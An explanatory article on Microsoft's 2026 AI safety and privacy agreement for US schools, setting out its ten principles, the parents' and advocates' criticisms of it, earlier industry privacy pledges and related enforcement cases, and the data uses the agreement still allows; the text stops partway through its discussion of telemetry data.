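# Critics of Microsoft's 2026 safety and privacy commitments for AI in schools

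## What did Microsoft promise schools in 2026?

In 2026 Microsoft made two public commitments about the artificial intelligence it sells to American schools. On 7 September it signed a contract, the AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools (the Standard), with a teacher-training body of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union. On 2 December it published "Understanding AI for Schools" (the guide), a plain-language document for families and schools. Both concern generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. Microsoft's best-known generative AI product is the chatbot Copilot.

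Almost all of Microsoft's binding commitments date from September, although the pledge may appear to date from December. Microsoft had already agreed to produce the guide under the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools Memorandum of Agreement* (2026), the 31-page text of the Standard. On the day the guide came out, Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools*, written for the education news site EdSurge, reported that some observers wanted more.

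### How the agreement came about

The union had already been working toward rules like these. According to the AFT's announcement of the deal, it published nine principles for classroom technology in 2024, and in 2025 it announced the National Academy for AI Instruction (the Academy), which trains teachers on the use and misuse of AI. In May 2026, AFT president Randi Weingarten called in a speech for an enforceable standard on data privacy. She also wanted a ban on student-facing AI, the tools that students use themselves, in elementary schools. The Standard addresses the privacy demand but lets schools decide which students may use AI and at what age.

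The AFT says the talks took months. If so, Microsoft was negotiating well before New York City and Los Angeles restricted student use of AI in the first days of September, though the announcement came about a week later and can look like a response.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, signed for the company on 7 September. Weingarten signed the same day for the other party, the Academy, which Microsoft helps to fund. They announced the agreement on 9 September with Michael Mulgrew, president of the AFT's New York City affiliate, and Microsoft (2026) posted the announcement on its news site. The commitments run for two years from signing and lapse unless both sides renew them in writing. The signature pages have blank lines for other AI companies, and Anthropic has since joined.

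### How the promises reach a school

Public schools in the United States belong to roughly 13,000 local districts, which usually buy the software. A purchase tends to involve several documents, none of them signed by parents: a license that sets out the products and the price, a data privacy agreement that governs what the vendor may do with student records, and sometimes an addendum to meet state or local requirements. The district's IT administrators then decide which features to switch on, and for whom.

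The Standard is an agreement between Microsoft and the Academy, so it becomes part of a district's contract only if the district asks, which is called opting in. The Standard requires Microsoft to run a simple process for these requests and gave it 90 days from signing to make the protections available. In its fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, Microsoft said they would be available from 1 November, five weeks before that deadline. Merod (2026), in *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft*, gave the same date for all districts nationwide.

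Districts must opt in to the protections, which Microsoft says they can add to a new or existing agreement without renegotiating or renewing it. The wording may differ from the Standard's, as long as the terms meet or exceed its substantive protections. Microsoft has also agreed to encourage districts to adopt the protections, but a district that never asks for them keeps its existing contract. Some of the publicity makes this unclear. When Smith said in the AFT's announcement that Microsoft would "extend this agreement to every school district", he was promising to offer it to every district.

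The Standard is also limited to what it defines as Educational Products, which are generative AI services that a company designs and markets primarily for students, educators and administrators, and that people use by signing in under a school's agreement. The definition excludes general-purpose office, search and communication software, even where schools license it.

### The ten principles

Most of the commitments concern Covered Data, the Standard's term for student data plus data from educators, administrators and the district. Student data is defined broadly and includes grades, students' prompts, the AI's answers, location and device identifiers. Covered Data excludes Telemetry Data, technical information about how a product runs and is used, stripped of anything that could reasonably identify a student or teacher.

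In outline, the ten principles are these:

1. Microsoft may not use Covered Data to train or improve any AI model, apart from a narrow exception for safety and security.
2. Its products may collect only the data they strictly need, and tracking, long-term profiling or biometric collection requires the district's explicit written approval.
3. The district and its students own their data, which Microsoft may not sell or use for advertising, and the district controls export and deletion.
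4. AI may not make decisions for teachers or students without meaningful human review, and Microsoft may not offer companion-style features that foster emotional attachment.
5. Microsoft must hold or be pursuing independent security and privacy certifications, report data breaches within 72 hours, and answer for violations under the contract.
6. Microsoft must protect the data with measures such as encryption, limits on staff access and a yearly break-in test by an outside firm.
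7. Families must have plain-language information about the AI products and how they work.
8. The products must be accessible and fair to all students, and Microsoft must pay for an independent study of how AI products perform for different groups.
9. Districts get notice of significant new features and control over them, and can take their data to another vendor free of charge.
10. The bans on training with the data and selling it are permanent, and duties to delete data and report breaches continue after the contract ends.

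A company that signs has to keep all ten commitments for every Educational Product it supplies to a district that has opted in.

One-line versions of the commitments leave out the conditions, and so do the official summaries. For example, the AFT's press release promises that students "can never be tracked", but Principle 2 allows a district to approve tracking in writing. Microsoft's fact sheet does refer readers to the full text for the complete terms.

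### The laws in the background, and who answers for the data

Two federal laws already applied to much of this information. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), from 1974, covers education records at schools that receive federal money. It gives parents the right to see their child's records and seek corrections, and it generally requires their consent before a school discloses information that identifies the child. One exception lets a school share records with a vendor that works for the school under its direct control. According to Education Week (2026), a teacher who uploads student work to a chatbot without additional approval from the district might violate FERPA, because the work could identify individual students.

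The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires commercial online services to obtain a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services that are aimed at these children or whose operators know they are collecting data from them. The Standard requires compliance with both COPPA and FERPA, and any stronger protections of its own apply as far as the law permits. Weingarten argued for a contract in addition to these laws because FERPA "never envisioned the advent of AI".

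The Standard also distinguishes between a controller and a processor, as European data protection law does. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. If a district tells its students to save their essays in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, the district is the controller of those essays and Microsoft is the processor.

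The Standard assigns duties according to whether a company is a controller or a processor. In an addendum, Microsoft describes itself as a processor when it provides online services to its customers. Under Principle 2, a controller must have parental consent before it collects data from children under 13, where the law requires it. When the company is a processor, the district must either obtain that consent or choose which products to turn off, and Microsoft must supply a way to record which children have consent. A controller must also run its own process for answering parents' questions, while a processor need only give the district reasonable help in answering them. A district that uses Microsoft's products in the normal way is therefore responsible for a fair amount of the work that the Standard describes.

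### The guide of 2 December

Principle 7 gave Microsoft 90 days from the effective date to produce explanatory materials for educators and families. Counting from the signatures on 7 September, that period ended on 6 December, and Microsoft published the guide four days earlier. Because Principle 7 already required the guide, it was not a new concession to that autumn's critics.

In the materials, Microsoft had to describe the main features of its Educational Products, what they do, whether they are on or off by default, and what controls administrators have. It also had to answer common questions about privacy, safety and responsible use. During the 90 days, it had to review the drafts with the Academy and consider its comments in good faith. Once the materials are finished, Microsoft must send them to its US education customers, publish them on a public website, offer webinars about them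 and review them with the Academy every year. The contract treats all of this as general information, with no warranty.

THE Journal's *Microsoft Highlights AI Safety in New Guide for Schools* (2026) describes a guide in which Microsoft explains how its AI products for schools work, what safeguards they have and what choices administrators can make. To address the worry that students will let the software do their work, Microsoft offers a Copilot mode called Study and Learn, which encourages students to work through a problem before it gives them an answer. Administrators can restrict students to that mode, which shuts off the general-purpose Copilot features, including Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser.

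What a particular student sees depends on age and on several settings, which Microsoft's support pages lay out:

- The service blocks Copilot for any account that a school has marked as under 13, according to Microsoft's *Role-based onboarding with the Study and Learn Agent*.
- For school students aged 13 and over, Microsoft keeps Copilot Chat off until an administrator enables it.
- Once it is on, Study and Learn opens by default at the start of each new conversation in K-12 schools (kindergarten through twelfth grade), though an administrator can change that, as Microsoft's *Study and Learn Agent overview* explains.
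- Opening by default is not a restriction. Microsoft notes that students can still switch to the standard chatbot if their institution allows it.

Two 14-year-olds in neighboring districts could have different software under the same product name. One might have only the study mode, while the other could also open a general chatbot. A parent who wants to know which version their child has will have to ask the district, because the guide explains the settings but doesn't list which ones each school chose.

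Justin Spelhaug, who heads Microsoft Elevate, the division that oversees the company's work with schools, introduced the guide in a blog post the same day. In a line that THE Journal quotes, Spelhaug called the protections "commitments schools can hold us to". That fairly describes the Standard's data protections once a district has them in its contract, but it does not describe the guide.

### Microsoft's reasons, and the response from districts

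Microsoft presents the Standard as a stopgap. In their joint announcement, Microsoft and the union cited the lack of meaningful federal and state rules on AI in schools. Spelhaug told Keierleber that until such rules exist, companies need to build standards with labor and education systems. The complaint is about the lack of rules written specifically for AI. FERPA, COPPA and many state student-privacy laws were already in force, and Microsoft had to follow them with or without the Standard.

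The other reason is public distrust. Spelhaug said AI is "moving faster than the trust that we need to build", and that the Standard was a chance to raise the bar and address some of the skeptics' concerns. The fact sheet similarly says the commitments should give parents and educators greater confidence, and adds that they reflect principles Microsoft has long championed. There is no particular reason to doubt these explanations, but Microsoft also has products to sell. With large districts restricting student use of AI, it has an obvious interest in terms that make its tools easier for a school board to defend.

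By early December, a month after Microsoft opened the process, about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding the protections to their contracts, Spelhaug told Keierleber. An interested district must still request the protections, which bind Microsoft toward that district only once they are in its agreement. Even if all two dozen added them, they would make up fewer than one in 500 of the country's districts. They could still account for a larger share of its students, since the biggest districts enroll hundreds of thousands of children and the smallest only a few dozen.

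## Who wanted more, and what did they ask for?

Some critics who found Microsoft's commitments insufficient wanted better rules for AI in schools, binding on every company and not just those that volunteer. Others wanted no student-facing AI until someone shows that it helps children. A law modeled on the Standard might satisfy the first group, but it would do little for a parent who wants the software out of the classroom.

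Josh Golin and Elizabeth Laird commented in September, within a week of the announcement. Kelly Clancy and Amelia Vance appeared in EdSurge's article of 2 December. Their remarks were also about the Standard, not the guide.

### A parent and a privacy lawyer in December

In 2025, Kelly Clancy joined other parents to demand a temporary ban on AI in New York City's classrooms. Clancy lives in Brooklyn, has three children in the city's public schools and holds a doctorate in political science. Keierleber reports that her son, then in fourth grade, told her his class was phasing out physical books in favor of AI reading assessments. She founded Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, which belongs to the Coalition for an AI Moratorium in NYC Schools.

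The coalition wanted a two-year moratorium on generative AI in schools. Clancy signed Action Network's petition *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, whose organizers compared AI with cellphones, which they said the city's schools had banned "ten years too late". By June, thousands of parents and teachers had signed a petition for a two-year moratorium, according to a letter to the mayor and the schools chancellor that Class Size Matters (2026), a New York advocacy group, posted online. In an opinion article the same month, city council member Alexa Avilés and Clancy (2026) objected that the city was paying tens of millions of dollars to technology companies while ignoring requests for a pause.

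In September the city announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing AI in elementary and middle schools. Even that disappointed Clancy, so a privacy contract was unlikely to satisfy her. She told Education Week (2026) that the new policy "does not significantly change the material conditions of children in NYC schools", and she doubted that the city would strictly enforce its limits on screen time.

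She told Keierleber that the Standard was "a giant nothingburger" that failed to address parents' concerns about student well-being and learning. That is too harsh for the whole document, since other critics praised a good deal of it. But she was objecting to what it covers, and a promise that Microsoft won't train on a student's essays does little to reassure a parent who worries that a chatbot is doing his thinking.

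Amelia Vance, an attorney, founded and runs the Public Interest Privacy Center, a nonprofit that helps educators protect student data. As of early 2025, she was also chief counsel of the student privacy center at AASA, the national association of school superintendents, according to her biography in *Regulating AI in Education* (Vance, 2025). Superintendents run the districts that would have to opt in, so she knows the Standard's intended users well. She told Keierleber that the Standard is far from the first industry-led effort.

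In July 2025, when companies signed a White House pledge to support AI education, Vance told Education Week (2025) that she would rather see "fewer pledges and more proactive action". She wanted companies to name what they would do and the federal government to check that they were not making false promises about safety or effectiveness. Her comments were about the White House pledge. The Standard is more specific than a general pledge, but it does not involve any federal checking.

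### The April call for a five-year pause

Clancy had also backed a much broader demand five months before Microsoft signed its commitments. She was one of five writers of Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), published on 16 April. Fairplay is a Boston nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children. The signers called for a five-year pause on all student-facing generative AI from preschool through twelfth grade. At a City Hall rally that day, according to Class Size Matters, Clancy noted that Mayor Zohran Mamdani had said he doesn't use AI, and asked why the city was forcing children to use it.

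Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026) reports 120 organizations and 142 experts as signers, from the United States and Canada. The signers include pediatricians, speech therapists, teachers, the linguist Emily Bender, the law professor Zephyr Teachout and state legislators from Vermont and Minnesota. Many of the organizations had already campaigned against phones and screens in childhood, so the list is better evidence of an organized movement than of a consensus among education researchers.

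Under the call, generative AI products should stay out of schools until there is evidence that they will:

- improve learning without doing students' thinking for them or getting in the way of human relationships;
- show "absolute safety" for students, including on addiction, privacy, harmful content and mental health;
- not serve for cheating or plagiarism;
- give enough weight to privacy, civil rights, ethics, justice and the climate;
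- never take the place of teachers.

These conditions matter more than the five years. The signers wrote that products should stay out "until and unless" the evidence exists, so the pause would not automatically end in 2031. Taken literally, the conditions would ban these products permanently, because nothing that children use is absolutely safe and no company can guarantee that no student will ever cheat with its software.

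A more generous reading is that the signers want companies to prove their case before children use the products. In the press release, Emily Cherkin, another of the five writers, compared classroom AI to an untested drug that no children's hospital would prescribe. The comparison supports a demand for trials, but not for absolute safety, which no drug could meet. Regulators approve drugs with known side effects when the benefits are large enough.

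The scope of the pause is also unclear. The first description covers "student-facing" products, but a later one covers all products using generative AI "that impact children". The later description could include software that only teachers use, such as tools for grading essays or planning lessons.

The signers also asked governments to use the pause to commission independent audits of existing products, keep a registry of what schools use and where the data goes, and set up a vetting process for new products. They wanted governments to protect student data, end advertising and ban products designed to maximize engagement. Microsoft has since accepted some of these demands, including the ban on advertising, for districts that opt in.

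When Microsoft announced the Standard, Gioino (2026) wrote in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* that the practices the Standard restricts, such as training on student data and tracking students, were among the major reasons for the April call. Privacy is indeed the first of the six threats the signers list, but the other five are to children's skills, their mental health and education, teachers' professional role, academic integrity and the environment.

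### Two reactions in September

Josh Golin, Fairplay's executive director, responded on the day of the announcement. In Fairplay's *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), he applauded the AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), for securing "important protections". He singled out the limits on collecting data and the ban on using it for training and advertising. But he thought the agreement avoided the most important question, whether schools should use student-facing AI at all. Fairplay calls for the five-year pause on its use.

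Golin also wanted the protections in law. He argued that Congress and the states should already have set standards for the whole industry. State attorneys general could enforce them in court, and a private right of action would let individuals such as parents sue companies that break the law. A contract leaves enforcement to schools, which he thinks are in no position to do it. It also covers only one company, and he noted that students who get used to AI in class may keep using it at home, where they probably won't have these protections.

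He also worried about how people would read the deal. He hoped it would not "hoodwink policymakers" into thinking they no longer needed to legislate. He told the Associated Press that schools might take good privacy terms as a reason to use the product (Gecker, 2026, *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students*). Schools seem more likely to make their mistake than policymakers are to make theirs, because a superintendent who has to defend a purchase can point to the Standard, while lawmakers will keep hearing from the union that negotiated it that they still need to act.

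Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Gecker that there were important debates across the country about when and how schools should use AI, and that Microsoft's responsibility was to provide it in a form people could trust. He did not claim that the Standard settles whether children should use AI. That division of responsibility is reasonable, but it leaves districts to answer Golin's question.

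Elizabeth Laird, a director at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, was much more positive. She told Gecker that the agreement goes "above and beyond" what the law requires of school vendors. One example was Microsoft's commitment not to use details such as race, age and ZIP code, which can identify a person even without a name. Until now, she said, the privacy terms a district could get often depended on its financial clout. She hoped a common standard would take some of the pressure off individual districts.

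Laird cautioned that, until other companies sign, the agreement shows how hard it is to set standards for AI without legislation. She did not call for a particular law. Her view that the deal helps schools is compatible with Golin's view that it burdens them, because Laird was talking about negotiating a contract and Golin about enforcing one. A small district could get better terms than it could have won alone and still lack the staff to enforce them.

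The April call cites a 2025 report that Laird co-wrote on the risks of AI in schools. Her organization did not sign the call.

### Better rules, or no student AI for now

| Critic | Gap named | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly Clancy, Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces | Effects on well-being and learning | A two-year moratorium in New York City and a five-year pause nationally |
| Amelia Vance, Public Interest Privacy Center | The Standard is far from the first industry-led effort | In 2025, about another pledge: specific action by companies and federal checks |
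| Josh Golin, Fairplay | Whether AI belongs in schools; one company only; enforcement left to schools | A five-year pause, and a law that attorneys general and individuals can enforce |
| Elizabeth Laird, Center for Democracy and Technology | Other companies had not signed; no legislation | Wider adoption, with the burden of protecting privacy on companies |

Laird and Vance want better rules, while Clancy wants students to stop using the tools for now. Golin wants both, as do the signers of the April call, who expect governments to write the rules during the pause. The two demands are compatible, but the critics disagree about what students should do in the meantime. Someone who wants only better rules can accept children using Copilot while lawmakers write them, but Clancy and Golin can't.

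For the same reason, different evidence would change Laird's and Clancy's minds. If every large vendor accepted the Standard and a regulator enforced it, most of Laird's stated reservation would disappear, but Clancy would still want to know whether the software helps children learn.

The leaders of the unions behind the Standard share some of its critics' views. Gioino reported that Randi Weingarten, who signed it for the Academy, said at the announcement, "I want to have safeguards in law", and called the deal a very important first step. She also said the union would "keep fighting" for federal and state legal standards, according to *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026). In her May speech, she had gone beyond privacy and elementary-school AI, calling for no screens from kindergarten through second grade and no companion chatbots for anyone under 16.

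Michael Mulgrew, the UFT president, supports New York's moratorium as well as the Standard. He told Gioino that the union did not consider AI use appropriate from kindergarten through eighth grade "at this point in time". He told Sparks that he wants teachers already trained in AI to start examining the materials before the city considers lifting the moratorium.

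## Why do earlier industry pledges make critics doubtful?

When Microsoft signed the Standard, technology companies had been making public promises about student data for almost twelve years, and Microsoft had been among the first to make one. Randi Weingarten called the new agreement "a first of its kind" at its launch, K-12 Dive reported, but Amelia Vance told Keierleber that it was far from the first industry-led effort. Vance is more convincing on privacy, because districts could already get most of the same terms, but Weingarten's claim is plausible for the rules specific to AI.

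Earlier industry pledges have a mixed record. Two companies that signed the best-known pledge later faced federal charges over the data of millions of children, and one of those cases took more than four years to finish.

### The Student Privacy Pledge

On 7 October 2014, the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, and the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, released the Student Privacy Pledge. The first fourteen signers included Microsoft and Edmodo, an online classroom platform, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Student-Privacy Pledge for Ed-Tech Providers Draws Praise, Criticism*. Google and Apple were not among them, according to Inside Privacy's *Microsoft and Other Leading K-12 School Service Providers Pledge*. Microsoft said in *Our pledge to safeguard student privacy* (2014) that it was honored to be a charter signatory and wanted all major providers to join.

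Signers accepted a dozen commitments. Those that Tech & Learning listed at the time included promises not to sell student information or target advertising based on behavior, and to use the data only for authorized educational purposes. Companies also promised to limit how long they kept the data, let parents see and correct it, and maintain comprehensive security. The Standard has a counterpart to each of these promises.

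Signing the Pledge was voluntary, but breaking it could have legal consequences. If a company advertised its signature and then sold student data, it could be pursued for deception by a state attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law. The Future of Privacy Forum intended the Pledge to work this way, according to its *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025). But the Pledge was not a contract with any school, so a district that caught a company breaking it depended on a regulator choosing to act.

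The Forum did some enforcement itself. It placed the College Board, which runs the SAT, under review over concerns that the College Board's partners were passing on student information. It restored the College Board's standing after the organization prohibited the practice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The College Board's Student Privacy Pledge Status*. If a company wouldn't cooperate, the Forum could do little more than remove it from the list and report it.

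Some advocacy groups doubted from the Pledge's first day that self-regulation would protect students. Two years later EFF, a digital rights group, praised the attempt to set norms but argued that the Pledge's loopholes "prevent it from actually protecting student data". After the Forum revised the Pledge in 2020, Ferrari (2021) wrote for EFF in *FPF's 2020 Student Privacy Pledge* that the new version still gave schools, parents and students "false assurance".

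The Forum retired the Pledge on 25 April 2025, after nearly 500 companies had signed it. It explained that more than 40 states had passed student privacy laws since 2014, many of them stricter than the Pledge, and that those laws applied to companies whether or not they had signed. The Forum's John Verdi also told Mollenkamp (2025), in *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away*, that the Pledge had not been designed for the problems AI raises and that it made more sense to start again.

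Josh Golin fears that the Standard will persuade policymakers they no longer need to legislate. Most states passed those laws even though the Pledge had White House backing and hundreds of signers. Some might have acted sooner or gone further without it, but voluntary promises clearly don't always prevent legislation.

The way the Pledge ended is less reassuring, because former signers must honor it only for data they collected while they belonged. Companies can also leave the Standard. Microsoft's agreement lets it withdraw on 60 days' written notice, although the ban on training AI with the data it already holds is permanent.

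### Illuminate Education

Illuminate Education sold software that schools used to track grades, attendance, behavior and special-education needs. According to the FTC, the company said on its website that it protected "your data like it's our own" and promised in contracts with school systems to encrypt student data. It also advertised that it had signed the Pledge, according to the California Attorney General's complaint in *People v. Illuminate Education, Inc*.

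In January 2020, an outside vendor warned Illuminate of many weaknesses in its network, but the company did not adequately fix them. Around 28 December 2021, a hacker broke in using the credentials of an employee who had left more than three years earlier. A monitoring tool recorded over forty suspicious events, but it could not send alerts, and nobody at Illuminate read its logs. The company discovered the breach on about 8 January 2022, when its software began to malfunction.

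By then the hacker had accessed the records of 10.1 million students, including birth dates and health-related information. Illuminate had stored student data in plain text, despite promising to encrypt it. It then waited nearly two years to tell some of the affected districts, which together had more than 380,000 students.

The Future of Privacy Forum acted first, asking Illuminate in 2022 whether it had encrypted all student information. The company would not confirm that it had. The Forum removed Illuminate from the Pledge and referred the matter to the FTC and the attorneys general of California and New York, according to the Forum's *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge*.

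The government cases took much longer. California, New York and Connecticut announced settlements worth $5.1 million in November 2025, almost four years after the breach. That is a little over a dollar per affected student in the three states, based on the student numbers in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025). The FTC filed its own complaint late that year. EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) gives 5 June 2026 as the date the FTC's order became final.

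The FTC ordered Illuminate to run a proper security program, delete data it doesn't need and stop misrepresenting its practices. The agency announced no fine for the breach itself, though each violation of a final order can cost a company up to $51,744.

The Pledge gave the attorneys general some help in their case against Illuminate. They accused the company of falsely claiming to comply with the Pledge, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Key Takeaways from California, Connecticut, and New York's $5.1M Settlement* (2025).

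The settlement was also the first enforcement of its kind under California's and Connecticut's student data laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *California, NY, Connecticut Join in Student Privacy Enforcement* (2025). California's case was based mostly on such laws, which supports Golin's demand for legislation.

The case also shows that a contract doesn't guarantee security, since Illuminate had contracts and the break-in still happened. The Standard is more specific than the promises the FTC described. In a technical addendum, Microsoft agreed to revoke departing employees' access within 24 hours and to fix serious flaws within 30 days of finding them. Illuminate would have avoided this break-in if it had followed the first rule, but a company can neglect even a specific rule.

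### Edmodo

Edmodo, which offered free virtual classrooms, deliberately collected students' names, email addresses, birth dates and phone numbers, and used personal information to serve ads. THE Journal (2023) reported that the government charged the company with collecting data unrelated to education from at least 36 million American children without their parents' consent. Edmodo closed its US service in September 2022, while the FTC was investigating.

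The FTC based its case on the children's privacy law COPPA and on its own power to stop unfair practices. The settlement included a $6 million penalty, which the government suspended because Edmodo couldn't pay. If the company returned to the United States, it would have to follow strict rules on children's data. The order also required Edmodo to delete any models or algorithms it had built with data collected without proper consent.

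Edmodo told schools that they were "solely" responsible for complying with COPPA, a claim the FTC called false. The Standard also leaves parental consent to the district when Microsoft acts as a processor. But the arrangements differ, because COPPA lets schools consent on parents' behalf if the data serves only an educational purpose and the company explains what it collects, and Edmodo met neither condition. Microsoft has promised not to use the data for advertising, so its division of duties is easier to defend if it keeps that promise.

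Neither case involved Microsoft or shows that the company will break its commitments, but both show why a parent might want more than a signed pledge.

### The contract districts already had

Before 2026, districts already had a stronger tool than the Pledge. In 2020, the Student Data Privacy Consortium, a group of schools, states and vendors, released the first National Data Privacy Agreement. This model contract is for districts that can't afford to negotiate their own, and it saves vendors from signing a different one with each district, according to the Access 4 Learning Community's *National Data Privacy Agreement v2* (2025).

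One district signs the agreement with a vendor, and the vendor also signs a general offer of the same terms. Other districts in the state can then accept the offer without negotiating. Opting in to the Standard works similarly, except that Microsoft's offer is national. Districts and vendors have signed more than 222,000 of the consortium's standard agreements, including earlier versions, since 2016, according to EdLaw's *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)*.

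The current text, Williams's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*, overlaps heavily with the Standard. Under both, the district controls its student data and can enforce the terms as a contract. The main differences are these:

| Subject | National Data Privacy Agreement, version 2.2 | The Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | No targeted advertising | No use of Covered Data for any advertising |
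| Notice of a data breach | Within 72 hours of confirming it | Within 72 hours of confirming or reasonably suspecting it |
| Deletion at the district's request | Within 60 days | Within 180 days |
| Teachers' own data | Outside the agreement | Inside it |
| AI training | No specific clause | Ban, with a safety exception |
| Memory files, companions and agents | No specific clause | Specific rules |

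The Standard is weaker on deletion, despite the words "Highest Level of Protection" on its cover. A district that already has the 60-day term can keep it, because the Standard cannot reduce stronger protections in an existing agreement.

### What is new in the Standard

The ban on AI training is only partly new. The model contract already lets a vendor use student data only for the service the district bought, so a company that trained a general-purpose chatbot on identifiable essays would probably have broken it. Some customers had gone further, as in a Colorado agreement posted by Wilson Language Training (2026) that expressly bars using student data to train AI. Microsoft had also said that it did not use prompts, responses or files from its Microsoft 365 apps to train its foundation models, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Reaffirms Privacy Commitments as AI and Data Concerns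 Grow*.

The larger change concerns de-identified data, which is student data with identifying details removed. The model contract lets vendors use it to develop and improve their educational products. The Standard forbids training AI on it, and the ban also covers data Microsoft collected before signing. Microsoft may still use Telemetry Data for other product improvements.

The model contract has no direct equivalent to the rules on memory files. A memory file is anything an AI product saves about a user between sessions, such as a note that a student struggles with fractions. If a product keeps these files, students must be able to see them, erase them and use the product with memory switched off. For younger children, a parent can do this through the district.

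The other two additions govern how the software behaves, which the older promises barely addressed. Microsoft may not offer features designed to simulate friendship, foster emotional dependency or keep students engaged for longer than the learning task requires. Because the rule covers only features designed for these purposes, a student could become attached to an ordinary study chatbot without Microsoft having broken it.

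Districts must be able to switch off agents (AI features that take actions on a user's behalf) for students. Features that act outside Microsoft's own systems, for instance by making a purchase on another company's website, must be off until an administrator enables them. It is less clear which rule applies to an agent that hands in homework through Microsoft's own classroom software. The off-by-default rule covers only outside actions, but a later sentence requires the district's explicit approval for "any such capability" without specifying which capabilities that includes.

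## What can Microsoft still do with school data?

Even in a district that has opted in, Microsoft can still use some students' messages to improve its safety tools, and de-identified data about how its products run to improve those products. It is not allowed to train a general-purpose chatbot on children's essays, although the wording about safety leaves a little doubt. There is more doubt about which products the rules cover. They may not cover Copilot Chat, the general chatbot Microsoft offers to both schools and workplaces.

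### The ban on training

Under the Standard, Microsoft may not use Covered Data to "train, fine-tune, update, benchmark, or otherwise improve any AI model". Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, known as weights, so that its answers come closer to a set of examples. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material. Benchmarking means measuring how well a model performs, so Microsoft may not use real student questions even to compare two versions of Copilot.

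The ban covers text, audio, images, video and activity logs, along with anything derived from them. It applies even if names are removed or students' records are merged into averages. Microsoft may use synthetic data, meaning artificial examples, only if it was made without Covered Data. For instance, Microsoft couldn't have a model write imitations of real student essays and then train on the imitations.

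The same ban applies to Microsoft's subsidiaries, subcontractors and partners, which matters because Microsoft doesn't build every model it supplies. In 2025, Copilot Chat ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to THE Journal's *Copilot Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot to Become Available for Teen Students* (2025). The ban doesn't cover outside models that users add themselves, so a district that connects one would need to check what its maker does with the data.

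The ban also covers data that Microsoft collected before it signed, but the Standard doesn't require the company to delete or retrain models already trained on that data. The FTC did require this of Edmodo. The omission may not matter much, since Microsoft had already said that it didn't train its foundation models on prompts or files from its Microsoft 365 apps.

The ban continues to apply to Covered Data that Microsoft gathers under the protections, even after the Standard and the district's contract end. If Microsoft still holds a fourth grader's prompts when she is thirty, the ban will still apply to them. Anything students type after the protections end would need a new agreement to be covered.

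### The safety and security exception

Microsoft may process Covered Data when reasonably necessary to detect, prevent, investigate or repair harm to users. The harms listed include self-harm, child sexual abuse material, grooming, threats of violence and bullying. The exception also covers threats to the products, such as break-ins and software vulnerabilities, although Gecker described it as one for data that could help protect students.

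Microsoft has to meet all of these conditions:

- It may process only the minimum data reasonably necessary for the safety or security purpose.
- It may not use the data for general model training, personalization, profiling, advertising, market research or unrelated products.
- It may keep the data only as long as that purpose or the law requires, and must then delete or de-identify it.
- It must keep records that demonstrate its compliance and make them available for review on request.
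- It may not use the data to improve a general-purpose or generative model, except to the limited extent that it is testing or improving a specific safety tool.
- If anyone challenges what it did, Microsoft has to show that it met every condition, and the exception has to be read narrowly.

The only significant training Microsoft may still do with school data is to improve its safety tools. Suppose a student tells a chatbot that she doesn't want to be alive. A classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, might flag her message as a sign of self-harm. Microsoft may use the message to protect her and to make the classifier better at detecting similar messages.

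There is a good case for letting Microsoft reuse these messages. Children write about distress in slang, jokes and misspellings, and a classifier tested only on invented examples will probably miss some of it. But the messages are among the most private a child will ever type, and a parent who has read only that Microsoft won't train on student data would probably be surprised that it may reuse them.

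The wording is less clear when the safeguard is part of the chatbot. The Standard allows a safety function to be "technically integrated into a broader model". Much of a modern chatbot's caution about self-harm comes from its training, and improving that caution can mean changing the weights of the whole model. Microsoft could argue that the exception permits this because the change would improve a specific safeguard.

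A district would have the better reply, because the exception rules out general improvement of generative models and Microsoft has to prove that it stayed inside the limits. If the Academy asks, a senior Microsoft officer must also confirm in writing each year that no improvement derived from Covered Data passed from a safety system into any other model or product. That promise is easy to apply to a separate classifier but much harder to apply when the safety system and the chatbot are the same model. The Standard would be clearer if it barred that kind of training.

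### Is Telemetry Data a loophole?

The Standard defines Telemetry Data as de-identified "technical and operational data" but gives no examples. Records of crashes, loading times and how often people open a feature seem to qualify, as long as no one could reasonably link them to a particular student or educator.

Microsoft may use this data for "product improvements", as well as for security, debugging and planning how much computing capacity it needs. It may not use it, directly or indirectly, for:

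- training generative models;
- profiling students or personalizing the AI's answers to them;
- advertising or marketing;
- inferring how individuals behave.

Principle 1 states that "De-identification is not a loophole". The next line lets Microsoft use de-identified data as Telemetry Data. The two lines are compatible on training, because Microsoft may not train a generative model on student data even with the names removed, whatever it calls the data.

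De-identification does affect what Microsoft may use for product development, though. Principle 3 bars Microsoft from using Covered Data to develop products, but a usage record can become Telemetry Data once Microsoft removes anything that points to a person, and Microsoft may then learn from it. Microsoft's fact sheet lists product development among the forbidden uses of customers' data and doesn't mention telemetry. Gecker's article also reported the ban without the exception, while Sparks did report the exception.

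Most of what this allows is ordinary engineering, such as counting crashes to improve the software. But two parts of the wording could cause arguments.

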